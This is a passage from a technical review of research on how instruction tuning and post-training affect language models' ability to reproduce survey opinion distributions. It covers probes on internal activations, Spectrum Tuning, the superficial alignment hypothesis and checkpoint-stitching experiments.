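Here P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's, and U gives every option an equal share. In practice, the denominator is averaged over the dataset, because it would be zero for any question on which people split evenly across the options. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and predicting U for every question scores 0 on average.

On questions where people largely agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The advantage shrank steadily on questions with more disagreement and disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8. The base models did better on the questions that divided people most. The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.942, but this is a correlation between averages over groups of questions, which vary much less than single questions do.

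The scoring may explain much of the pattern. Suppose the average flat-guess error in a dataset is 0.30. On a question that splits people 50/50, a flat answer scores 100 and an 80/20 answer scores 0. On a question that splits them 90/10, the flat answer scores −33 and the 80/20 answer scores 67. A model with flat probabilities will do well on divided questions even if it has no knowledge of public opinion, and any training that makes it favor one answer will look harmful on those questions. If the base models' probabilities were fairly flat, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with census questions, some of their advantage on divided questions doesn't depend on such knowledge.

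The comparison also changes both the type of model and the method of measurement. Hu and colleagues read the base models' token probabilities but had the tuned models state percentages, because those methods worked best for each type. That is sensible for finding the best simulator, but it means comparing a distribution that a base model produces with one that a tuned model describes.

This also affects their analysis of causes. They estimate that tuning directly improves the score by 6.46 points, probably through better instruction following, and lowers it by 1.74 points through reduced entropy. The direct effect includes whatever the tuned models gained from being able to state percentages. We cannot infer from the analysis how well an assistant would do if it had to produce the answers itself.

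Some fine-tuning improves simulation without narrowing the answers. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored higher than its base model and kept that model's strength on questions that divide people. But its overall score was 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama, which did better on questions where people agree.

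In a separate part of the benchmark, five leading models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower when estimating a particular group's answers instead of the whole population's. The drop was about 1 point for groups defined by gender, 5 for political groups and 10 for groups defined by how religious they are. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drop would probably be smaller on an ordinary survey. Difficulty with sampling cannot explain the drop, because the models stated their estimates.

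### The right answer with the wrong probability

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, avoided the problem of mixed methods by reading token probabilities from both the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many of their tasks test whether a model can adjust to a description and several examples in the prompt. For instance, the prompt might give a person's answers to some questions, and the model has to predict that person's next answer.

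Across 76 combinations of model and task, the post-trained version was significantly less accurate than the base model in 35 and significantly more accurate in 7. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot replies a person prefers, which is close to what developers train assistants for. Each post-trained model used the best of three prompt formats, including the base model's, so an unsuitable format probably doesn't explain the losses. The models also hadn't become worse at learning from examples in general, since accuracy on tests of ordinary capabilities rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

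Predictions of individual answers to the World Values Survey show what kind of damage this was. The probabilities here are calculated from the losses that Sorensen and colleagues report. Each is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to people's real answers.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, base | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy, post-trained | 40.4% | 40.6% | 39.4% |
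| Probability of the real answer, base | 22% | 18% | 21% |
| Probability of the real answer, post-trained | 1.7% | 1.3% | 17% |

The post-trained models picked the person's actual answer almost as often as their base models did. But when Gemma and Qwen were wrong, they had often assigned that answer almost no probability. They kept most of the information needed to predict what someone would say, but their probabilities no longer reflected how uncertain the prediction was. Llama changed much less, so the size of this effect depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

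#### Matching whole distributions

The researchers then tested how closely token probabilities matched whole distributions, using seven datasets. Most of these record people's answers, while one concerns random draws from an urn. They measured the error with Jensen–Shannon divergence. If M is the average of the distributions P and Q, this is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

which is 0 when the two are identical. Post-training increased the error in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on the urn.

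Spectrum Tuning is a different way to fine-tune a base model. The researchers collected tasks from more than 40 sources, many of which record how individual people answered, and set some sources aside for testing. Each training example contains a task description followed by a series of outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. Because many different outputs can follow the same description, the model keeps its loss low by giving each one a suitable probability rather than always choosing the most common one.

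| Model | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 |
| Ordinary post-training | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning from base weights | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning from post-trained weights | 0.069 |

Spectrum Tuning matched distributions better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons on datasets it had not trained on, and worse in one. This shows that training a model to follow a task description need not narrow its answers. We still can't tell from this what an ordinary assistant retains, because the standard version of the method starts from the base weights and skips ordinary post-training.

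The last row of the table comes closer to answering that question. In one variation, training started from the post-trained weights instead, and the models reached the same average divergence. The test data came from other sources, so the models cannot have simply memorized the answers during this training. Ordinary post-training had evidently not destroyed anything the models needed to reach the same average result.

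That suggests the knowledge survives but does not prove it. A narrow model can reduce its divergence a lot just by learning to spread its probability more evenly, and the new training may also have taught it general patterns in how people answer surveys. The average also covers different kinds of tasks, so it does not show whether knowledge of any particular group came back.

### An assistant playing a part, or a narrower output

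Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answers through an assistant character. They draw on the persona selection model, a theory that researchers at Anthropic put forward in 2026. It holds that a base model can continue a text as many different characters, and that post-training makes it settle on one, the assistant. In their account, a model told to answer as a Protestant gives the assistant's impression of a Protestant. Its answers lose the variety of real Protestants because they all pass through the same character. Its stated estimates can remain accurate because giving helpful answers to factual questions is part of that character.

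They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training reduces the entropy of the model's output without involving any character. The model would still give a Protestant's most likely answer, but far too often. Stated estimates would suffer less because they involve no sampling.

Much of the evidence fits the simpler explanation. Post-trained models also fail to sample from coins and urns, where there is no respondent to imitate. In the World Values Survey test, Gemma's and Qwen's choices barely changed, although their probabilities became far too extreme. Jang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by varying the prompts for simulated respondents. The error fell most on the questions where this added the most entropy to a respondent's answers. Each unit of added entropy (measured with natural logarithms) reduced the distance from the real answers by about 0.27. Raising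 the temperature to 1.5 reduced it by a similar 0.21 per unit, but added very little entropy in total. Changes to spacing and punctuation added almost no entropy and had no effect on accuracy.

But reduced entropy can't explain everything. Sharpening a distribution never changes which answer is most probable, yet when models simulate a group, they often favour a different answer from the one they give as the group's most common. Bang and colleagues also found that when the open models answered as one person, the probabilities were often too broad, so that two draws agreed less often than a real person's answers on two occasions. The gap between the parties was still too large. Narrowing each person's answers would not produce both results, so the models must also be moving the typical Democrat and the typical Republican too far apart.

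This could also happen without an assistant character. A model may have learned an exaggerated link between party and opinion from what people write about politics, and a prompt that lists a person's party may bring it out. The base models that made party members too alike had no assistant character. Neither narrower output nor an assistant character explains why the stated estimates for very conservative people became worse after post-training. Narrower output should not affect percentages written as text in that way, and playing a helpful assistant should not make a model get that group wrong. Post-training may have changed what these models convey about conservatives as well as how much their answers vary.

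Comparing the models at equal entropy would help separate the explanations. Researchers could lower a base model's temperature until its answers are as concentrated as the assistant's, then check whether it exaggerates the same group differences by the same amount. If it does, they need not assume that a character intervenes. They could also give both versions the same interview transcript, because part of the difference that Grief-Albert and colleagues found may come from the prompts. Grief-Albert and colleagues propose looking inside the models to see whether answers for different groups pass through shared internal representations.

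## Reading opinion distributions from a model's internal activations

To train a probe, researchers run prompts through a language model, record its internal state at some point in the network, and fit a small statistical model that predicts something about each prompt from the recorded numbers. The language model's own weights do not change.

### From a left–right scale to shares of answers

A simple case comes from Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They prompted three chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, to write a statement by each of 552 politicians: the members of the US Congress of 2019 to 2021 and the president. For each prompt, they recorded the output of every attention head, a component that brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. They then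 fitted a separate linear probe to each head:

ŷ = θ · x.

Here x is the head's activation, a list of numbers, and θ is a list of weights of the same length. ŷ is the politician's predicted position on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Political scientists calculate the real positions, called DW-NOMINATE scores, from voting records.

Kim and colleagues trained the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. The best head in each model ranked the unseen politicians with a correlation of about 0.85. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so such probes can't predict arbitrary labels.

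Much of the 0.85 correlation could come from separating the two parties. They were about equal in size and their scores hardly overlap, so a probe that separated them perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would reach about 0.75. The same probes, without retraining, also ranked 400 US news outlets by slant with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, which is better evidence for a general left–right scale. Adding the probes' weights to the activations while the models wrote essays also moved the essays to the left or right. These post-trained models therefore contain a left–right scale that can influence what they write. The scale may be mostly American, since Kim and colleagues report only modest accuracy for the politics of other countries.

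A position on this scale is not an opinion distribution. It does not tell us what share of conservatives supports a particular policy. To predict shares, Jahanparast and colleagues gave the probe one list of weights for each answer option:

p̂(k) = exp(θₖ · x) / Σ exp(θⱼ · x),

where the sum runs over all the options j. The activation x comes from a prompt that names a group and asks a survey question, and p̂(k) is the predicted share of the group that chooses option k. If the three options of a question get scores θ · x of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3, exponentiating and rescaling them gives 58%, 29% and 13%. Training adjusts the weights so that these predictions come close to the real shares in polls.

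### Why the test questions have to be new

An activation in these models has 4,096 numbers, so a probe for two-option questions has 8,192 weights. Jahanparast and colleagues had only 603 such questions, so a probe could memorize which result went with each training question's activation. It would then predict those results accurately even if the language model had learned nothing about public opinion. They therefore trained the probes on 70% of the questions, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%.

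Splitting the data by question rather than by prompt matters because a probe trained on Democrats' answers to a question can predict Republicans' answers to the same question fairly well by repeating the Democrats' answers. Testing on new questions mostly prevents this. However, pollsters often ask a series of questions that differ by only a few words, such as how much confidence people have in the military, in scientists and in the police, and a random split will put some of a series in the training set and some in the test set.

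Testing on new questions also doesn't rule out that the probe itself has learned something, because it can still apply general patterns from the training polls to the test polls, such as how evenly people's answers tend to spread.

### How much closer the probes come

Jahanparast and colleagues compared probes with the models' own answer-token probabilities at predicting the opinions of 22 US demographic groups on a wide range of topics. They measured how far each was from people's answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used as a penalty in post-training. The table shows how much smaller the divergence was for the probes.

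| Model | Kind | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 66% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 67% | 50% |
| Vicuna-7B | Chat | 82% | 71% |

The first two names refer to base models. Vicuna is an earlier Llama model fine-tuned on conversations with a chatbot. The paper's main result, an improvement of 52% to 66%, matches the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no post-training. The best-known evidence that a model's internal state contains more information about opinions than its answers do therefore comes from a base model.

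Probes on the early layers did poorly. Accuracy rose quickly up to about layers 10 to 15 of the 32 and then stayed level until the last layer, so the later layers kept the information but added little to it. Probes that could also capture non-linear patterns were hardly any better. Jahanparast and colleagues also fine-tuned the language models on the survey data using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The probes achieved at least 85% of the improvement from this fine-tuning with nearly 300 times less computation.

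### What tuning the unembedding adds

If the last layer's state still contains the information, the loss must occur in the next step, the unembedding. Jahanparast and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning only Llama's unembedding. The divergence of the model's own answers fell by 61.8% on two-option questions and 46.4% on three-option questions, about nine tenths of the improvement from the probes.

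This result looks like strong independent support for a faulty readout, but it follows almost directly from the success of the probes. The unembedding has a list of weights uₖ for each token. Among the option letters, the model's probabilities are

P(k) = exp(uₖ · x) / Σ exp(uⱼ · x),

where x is now the last layer's state. This is the same formula as the probe's. Fine-tuning the unembedding on survey answers therefore amounts to training a probe on the last layer, with the letters' existing weights as the starting point. Since a probe on that layer worked, tuning the unembedding had to work about as well.

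The experiment shows that the gap arises at the unembedding. The model can give better answers without any change to the earlier layers, which would not be true if those layers had discarded the information. But the experiment does not show that anything damaged the unembedding. Its weights for the letter A have to work for every text in which an A might come next, including exam questions with a single correct answer, while a probe's weights only have to work for surveys. Weights fitted to one task will usually do better at it than weights fitted to everything, so "faulty readout" may be too harsh a description of a base model. The model may contain information that is useful for predicting surveys without having learned to give its answers in the same proportions as survey respondents.

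### Whether the probe supplies the calibration

The most serious doubt about these results is that some of the improvement may come from the probe's training data. The probe was trained on real surveys, whereas the language model's output was not fitted to them.

This doubt is hard to dismiss because the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes overconfidence severely. If people split 60/40 on a question, an output of 95/5 has a divergence of 0.56, while a flat guess of 50/50 has a divergence of 0.02. The flat guess's divergence is 96% lower, even though the guess contains no information about the question. A probe that had learned only that poll answers are usually fairly even could therefore show a large improvement over an overconfident model.

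A probe could also correct a model's preference for particular answer letters. If the activations for all prompts share a large component, the probe can use it to add a fixed amount to each option's score. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found such a component in a base model, where the internal states for 169 groups pointed in nearly the same direction. The probe could then correct a tendency to answer A regardless of the question by learning a few constants from polls.

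The probe might also learn general patterns of opinion from its training questions, for example that people tend to support popular-sounding programmes. The activations would then only need to represent what a question is about, because the probe would have learned from the polls how people respond to such questions. This would be more than calibration, but the knowledge would come from the polls rather than from the language model.

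Three comparisons would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could correct the model's own scores with a temperature and one constant per letter, fitted to the same training questions. They could train an identical probe on a simple numerical summary of the prompt's text, produced by a model with little knowledge of the world. They could also remove the group from the prompt to see how much of the probe's accuracy depends on it. If the original probe were still much more accurate, its advantage would have to come from what the language model had learned about groups and their opinions.

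#### A partial test on Mistral-7B

Robbani carried out part of such a test, mainly on the base version of Mistral-7B. The groups combine two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and the real answers come from 15 waves of Pew Research Center polls. Probes on the eleventh layer came 22% to 30% closer to people's answers than the model's answer-token probabilities did. For groups defined by age and party, these were the average errors, measured as Wasserstein distances:

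| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0.300 |
| The same, with the best temperature | 0.298 |
| Best probe | 0.211 |
| Average of the other groups' real answers | 0.133 |

The temperature correction made almost no difference. If the search covered very high temperatures, a flat guess can't have done much better than 0.298 either. The probe's advantage over the model therefore doesn't come just from spreading predictions more evenly. But changing the temperature never changes the order of the options, so this test does not rule out that the probe does better by correcting for the model's preference for certain answer letters.

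A bigger problem is that the group-blind baseline in the last row of the table beat every probe by a wide margin. To predict one group's answers to a question, Robbani averaged the other groups' real answers to it, using no information about the group itself. The probes could have learned these averages too, because Robbani tested them on new groups but not on new questions. When a probe predicted how Asian Hindus answered a question, it had already been trained on the other groups' answers to that question. Its advantage over the model could have come from learning the usual answers to each question.

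The tests by Jahanparast and colleagues are stronger in this respect, because their probes were not trained on the test questions. An average over 22 groups may still hide the same weakness. The success of the group-blind baseline suggests that answers often vary much less between groups than between questions, so a probe can come close to every group's answers by predicting how Americans in general would respond.

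#### Which group agrees more

For that reason, Robbani also checked whether the predictions put groups in the right order on each question. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and real orders.

| Source of the order | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Probe on the eleventh layer | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Model's own probabilities | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| Most that sampling error in the polls allows | 0.81 to 0.86 |

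The probe recovered almost nothing, and the model's answers did at least as well, so on this measure the model showed no hidden knowledge of groups.

Suppose the internal state were the sum of one part representing the question and another representing the group. A linear probe would then move Democrats towards option A by the same amount on every question, even though A is the liberal answer on some questions and the conservative answer on others. For the probe to order the groups correctly, the state must already combine the two parts into something like an expected answer. Robbani's probes show that this combination is not linearly readable at the eleventh layer of Mistral-7B, but they do not rule it out elsewhere. It might appear in a later layer, since Jahanparast and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising around that depth, or in larger models, since Mistral-7B dates from 2023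 and is small by current standards.

### A map of groups and its effect on answers

The model does represent how groups relate to one another more generally. For every pair of groups, Robbani calculated how far apart their real answers were, averaged over many questions, and how far apart the model's internal states were when a prompt described each group without asking anything. If groups that answer alike also have similar internal states, the two sets of distances will correlate. This method uses no probe, so it cannot pick up calibration from survey data.

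Robbani calculated the correlation at 1,089 places in the network. Some of these correlations would be high by chance, so Robbani selected the best attention head using some of the prompt wordings or groups and scored it on the rest. The second column below gives the range from these two checks. The last two columns show results for one head that did well for every kind of group, first with prompts that only describe a group and then with prompts that also ask a survey question.

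| Groups defined by | Best head, held out | One head, group only | One head, with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Some of this agreement comes from the wording of the group labels. People with neighbouring levels of education tend to answer alike, and the labels for those levels are also similar. A small sentence encoder, which only measures similarity between texts, reached 0.64 for education and income. Controlling for this similarity reduced the head's correlation for those groups from 0.67 to 0.35. The correlation stayed close to 0.6 for age and party, religion and party, and race and party, so the model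 had learned something about these groups beyond the similarity of their names.

A good map is compatible with the failure to order groups on single questions, because the map averages over hundreds of questions. A model could represent that young Democrats are generally far from old Republicans without representing which group is more worried about a particular issue.

#### Changing the group in the prompt

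Robbani then replaced the whole identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the model's answer came to the new group's real answers. The improvement was about 0.004, under 2% of the total error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 were 11 points apart, but changing the age group moved the model's answer by only 1.7 points.

On a second set of questions, changing the identity moved the answers by 3.2% of the error in the base model and 3.9% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The instruct model's total error was 0.66, nearly twice the base model's, although its small movements were more often in the right direction. The comparison is inexact because the instruct model belongs to a later release. Still, the base model's answers barely changed with the group, so post-training is not needed to explain that insensitivity.

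These figures come from the probabilities of option letters and may not apply to free-text answers. In free text, the base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested kept about two thirds of the real distance between groups. A model could express knowledge in an interview that it doesn't show when a survey prompt asks for an option letter.

#### Changing the internal state

Activations can correlate with opinions without affecting the model's answer. Researchers test for an effect by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

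Jahanparast and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a larger set. In the middle layers, they found features that were active almost only when the prompt mentioned a certain group. This is a modest finding on its own, since the prompt names the group. They then turned off one group's features and inserted another's at 5 to 25 times their normal strength. On average, this removed 44% of the divergence between the model's answer to the original prompt and its answer when the prompt names the other group. Switching from the lowest to the highest education level removed 94%.

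The features evidently help the group's identity affect the answer. But this measure uses the model's own answer for the other group as its target, and that answer may be wrong. If naming a different group barely changes the answer, as in Robbani's tests, even removing 94% of the difference between the two answers changes very little.

Robbani copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. Copying a single head with a good map did not reliably help, and for race and religion it moved answers away from the truth. Copying all 32 heads of the eleventh layer clearly worked only for groups defined by race and ideology, where it produced 42% of the effect of changing the prompt. The map for those groups was one of the weakest. Copying had no detectable effect at any layer for groups defined by education and income, even though their map was one of the strongest.

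Robbani concludes that a model can have a faithful map of groups and make little use of it when answering. This is well supported for prompts that only describe a group, but the last column of the table complicates it. When the prompt also included a survey question, the correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.10, so that head retained hardly any of the map by the time the model answered. Most of the tests also changed only one layer at a time, so they could miss information that the model carries in several layers at once.

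### Forecasting elections without fitting survey shares

One way to reduce the calibration problem is to train probes on something other than the shares they will later predict. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used statements from voting-advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat to train probes to recognize which party holds a given policy position. They did not use survey shares in training.

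Ball and colleagues used each party's probe to find matching value vectors, which are fixed directions in a model's weights. A layer adds these vectors to the internal state, more strongly for some inputs than others, and they can raise or lower the probability of particular words. The researchers then described voters by age, education, income, opinions and other attributes, and measured how strongly each description activated a party's vectors. They averaged these strengths over many described voters and compared the result with surveys from six national elections. They used base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with Qwen 3 14B.

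Several checks suggest that the vectors are connected to parties. The probes scored 0.99 out of 1 when classifying new policy statements, but only about 0.33 after the researchers shuffled the party labels. Strengthening the vectors made party names more likely even when the prompt asked about an unrelated topic such as ice cream flavours, whereas strengthening random vectors had no significant effect. The forecasts were also often more accurate than those from models given the same party positions in their prompts, so access to those positions doesn't explain the whole advantage.

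The internal forecasts were often closer to the surveys than the models' output probabilities were, but the improvement varied. In the United States and the United Kingdom, it was largest for age, education and employment. Results were weaker for the same kinds of attributes in New Zealand, and weak for voters' views on immigration in Germany.

#### How survey data can still enter

The forecast still uses some survey data, even though the probes are trained on party positions. For much of the comparison, Ball and colleagues predict how a party's voters divide by an attribute, such as the share in each age group. They weight their averages by how common each category is in the survey.

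Suppose that 25% of all voters are over 65 and that a model's internal signal is the same for everyone. The method would then predict that 25% of each party's voters are over 65. This forecast uses no information from the model, but it is accurate wherever age has little to do with how people vote. Output probabilities that exaggerated the link between age and party would do worse. This might explain part of the method's advantage for demographic attributes, which usually predict votes less well than political opinions do. Testing a forecast that gives every described voter the same signal would show how large that part is.

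Ball and colleagues also found that, in most countries and models, the internal forecasts beat the outputs more often after instruction tuning. They attribute this to post-training moving the outputs away from survey results, which is plausible given how strongly post-training concentrates answer-token probabilities. However, the increase could also come partly or entirely from better internal forecasts.

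### Gaps that were there before post-training

Post-training cannot have caused the gaps that Jahanparast and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B and Robbani found in Mistral-7B, because both are base models.

An ordinary explanation for these gaps is that pretraining text seldom contains thousands of people answering the same question with a letter. A model can learn a lot about who believes what from news articles and arguments without learning to turn that knowledge into probabilities for A, B and C. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models gave nearly uniform answers to census questions, which is also consistent with the models not having learned this task.

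To find out what post-training contributes, researchers have to compare the gap in an assistant with the gap in its own base model:

added gap = (output error − probe error) for the assistant − (output error − probe error) for the base model.

Suppose a base model's output has an error of 0.30 and a probe on its activations has an error of 0.21, a gap of 0.09. If the assistant's output has an error of 0.50 and its probe still has an error of 0.21, the gap is 0.29. Post-training accounts for 0.20 of that gap, and the other 0.09 was already in the base model. If the probe's error also rose, to 0.30, the assistant's gap would be only 0.20, even though its internal state had become less informative. The gap alone would not show that loss, so studies have to report the output and probe errors separately.

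We would expect Vicuna's larger improvement of 71% to 82% if post-training made outputs worse and left the internal state mostly intact. But the difference could also come from Vicuna's older base model, an earlier Llama that is not in the comparison. A relative improvement also does not show how accurate either the probe or the output was. For Mistral, Robbani measured the larger output error of the instruct version but trained probes only on the base version, so the instruct version's probe error, which the comparison needs, is missing.

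Robbani did follow the internal map of groups through further training in another model family, comparing Qwen3-8B-Base with two successors. Other researchers had trained these to simulate human behaviour, first on ten billion tokens of behavioural data and then with reinforcement learning. From the base model to the final one, the held-out correlations for the six kinds of groups changed by between −0.07 and +0.09, with no consistent direction, and the error of the models' answers changed by no more than 0.03. This training left both the map and the answers nearly unchanged, but it aimed to make models respond like people, so the result may not carry over to the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

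## Whether post-training changes the representation or its readout

Post-training might make a model's answers worse by changing what the model encodes about public opinion, or by changing only how it turns that knowledge into an answer. An influential hypothesis from 2023 implies that the knowledge should survive.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with users. If this is right, a small number of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers rated its replies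 at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Against text-davinci-003, the model that gave Biden an approval rating above 99%, the figure was 65%.

This shows that a base model needs little training to become a passable assistant, but not that the far longer post-training of an ordinary assistant changes equally little. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes much the same objection to the early evidence. More training does seem to reduce variety, since *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that answers become less diverse as the number of post-training examples grows. Larger base models gave no less diverse answers than smaller ones, so the lower diversity of larger assistants comes from post-training.

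The hypothesis is also vague about what counts as knowledge. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a quantity:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }.

Here θ is the model's weights, T is a task and δ is a target score. P is a program that can use the model and may contain a prompt, training data or extra weights. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score. No one can compute that minimum, so the researchers used the shortest programs they could find.

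The tests covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. Some programs of 151 kilobytes got strong results, but reaching the best scores with base models could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training cut this size by several orders of magnitude. The abilities were accessible before post-training, as the hypothesis implies, but making them easily accessible took a lot of information.

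Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure helps to separate the explanations for a narrow default, although they did not test survey answers. If an assistant merely suppresses a distribution, a prompt of a few hundred bytes should bring it out. If the readout is faulty, it would need corrected weights, and a probe with 8,192 weights at two bytes each takes 16 kilobytes however many questions it has to answer. If the knowledge is gone, the program has to contain the poll results and grows with every new question.

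### What a prompted base model can reproduce

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) supported the hypothesis without training any models. They first examined how post-training affects the variety of answers, using 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. The base version of Llama 2 7B mostly answered yes or no, and its answers varied. The chat version mostly presented both sides and did so consistently. On a second set of open-ended questions, the content that appeared only in the base model's replies was mostly unhelpful. They concluded that post-training had moved the useful variety from many different replies into a single longer one.

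That is less reassuring for surveys, because a model that has to pick one option can't present both sides. A reply that sets out two views also usually leaves out how many people hold each, so it fits a public split 50/50 as well as one split 90/10.

Lake and colleagues then tried to prompt base models to write like their chat versions. The most effective prompts contained examples of the chat model's replies and a summary of the reply to be matched. They measured similarity as the number of word stems that two replies share, divided by the number that appear in either. For Llama 2 on the open-ended questions, the closest of five base-model replies scored 0.33 on average, compared with 0.34 for two chat-model replies to the same question. On the controversial questions, the scores were 0.31 and 0.36.

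A base model contains something very close to the assistant's behavior, but this doesn't mean that the assistant keeps the base model's spread of answers. Suppose a base model answers A 55% of the time and B 45%, and its assistant always answers A. A prompt that makes the base model always answer A reproduces the assistant's behavior perfectly, whether the assistant still has B in its weights or has lost it completely. The informative experiment would try to recover the base model's answers, in their original proportions, from the assistant.

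Even in the direction Lake and colleagues tested, taking the best of five replies shows what a base model can write but not how often it would write it. They also note that they did not study the diversity of answers to subjective questions related to identity.

### Judgments with right answers

Comparing a model's internal states before and after post-training is a more direct test. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction separating true from false statements is nearly the same in base and post-trained models, but the direction associated with refusing a request differs. Opinion questions could resemble either case. Models learn what the public thinks from pretraining text, as they learn facts, but developers also train assistants to handle contested topics in particular ways, as they train them to refuse some requests.

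Laubrock traced where in the network an answer changes, comparing six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. In the main task, the models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The texts were chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, with human and AI versions of each.

Laubrock scored each answer by how much more probable the model made "AI" than "human", and measured sensitivity as

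d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

AUC is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, and z converts that probability into standard normal units. A d′ of 0 means the model performs at chance, and a negative value means it tends to score human texts higher than AI texts. A general bias towards answering "human" does not affect d′, because it shifts the scores of all texts equally.

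Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, which would reduce AUC from 50% to about 40% for a model that started at chance. With the main prompt, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, but it fell under all three wordings that Laubrock tried in only 8 of the 18.

Probes could still distinguish the texts, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well on the chat messages, so the wording contained enough information to distinguish them, but the models did not use it in their answers.

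#### Where the change sits

Laubrock also trained probes on a base model and applied them unchanged to the post-trained version, and vice versa. At the positions of the text itself, this transfer lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, it lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

A probe can fail to transfer because the information has changed form without being lost. But probes trained afresh on the post-trained model were also less accurate at the last position in four of the six families, on at least one kind of text, with the largest fall being 0.90. Some information was therefore lost, so the hypothesis holds better for how these models represent the text than for the information that reaches the answer.

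Two further experiments combined parts of different checkpoints, the versions of a model saved after each training stage. Stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. Activation patching runs one checkpoint and replaces its internal states at chosen positions with those from another. The table shows results on the textbook summaries for Apertus, an open model with 32 layers.

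| Model | d′ |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers base, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, the rest base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with base states for the text | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, with base states after the text | 0.41 |
| Base, with fine-tuned states for the text | 0.43 |
| Base, with fine-tuned states after the text | −0.42 |

The first 8 layers determined the result. If fine-tuning had changed only the last steps of the computation, the upper layers would have determined it instead. However, both stitched models fall outside the range between the two originals, so stitching can produce effects of its own, and the result should be treated with some caution.

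The last four rows show the results of patching at layer 16. Replacing the states for the text made almost no difference, while replacing the states for the question and the answer cue after it transferred the whole change. At lower layers, the text states carried part of the change in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. "Readout" in this sense includes much of the network, not just the unembedding, where Jahanparast and colleagues located the gap in a base model.

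In most cases the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning, the stage where Karouzos and colleagues saw most of the variety on contested topics disappear.

#### When post-training repairs an answer

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The Apertus base model tended to rank false statements above true ones (d′ = −0.88), although probes separated them perfectly. After fine-tuning, the d′ of its answers rose to 4.54, the maximum.

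This repair sometimes changed the model's representation of the statement, as it did in OLMo 2. Copying the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already read the new representation correctly.

To investigate why post-training would damage one judgment and repair another, Laubrock searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true but none to judge who wrote a text. Laubrock tested whether such examples matter by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles.

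| Texts | Without the judgments | With the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 |

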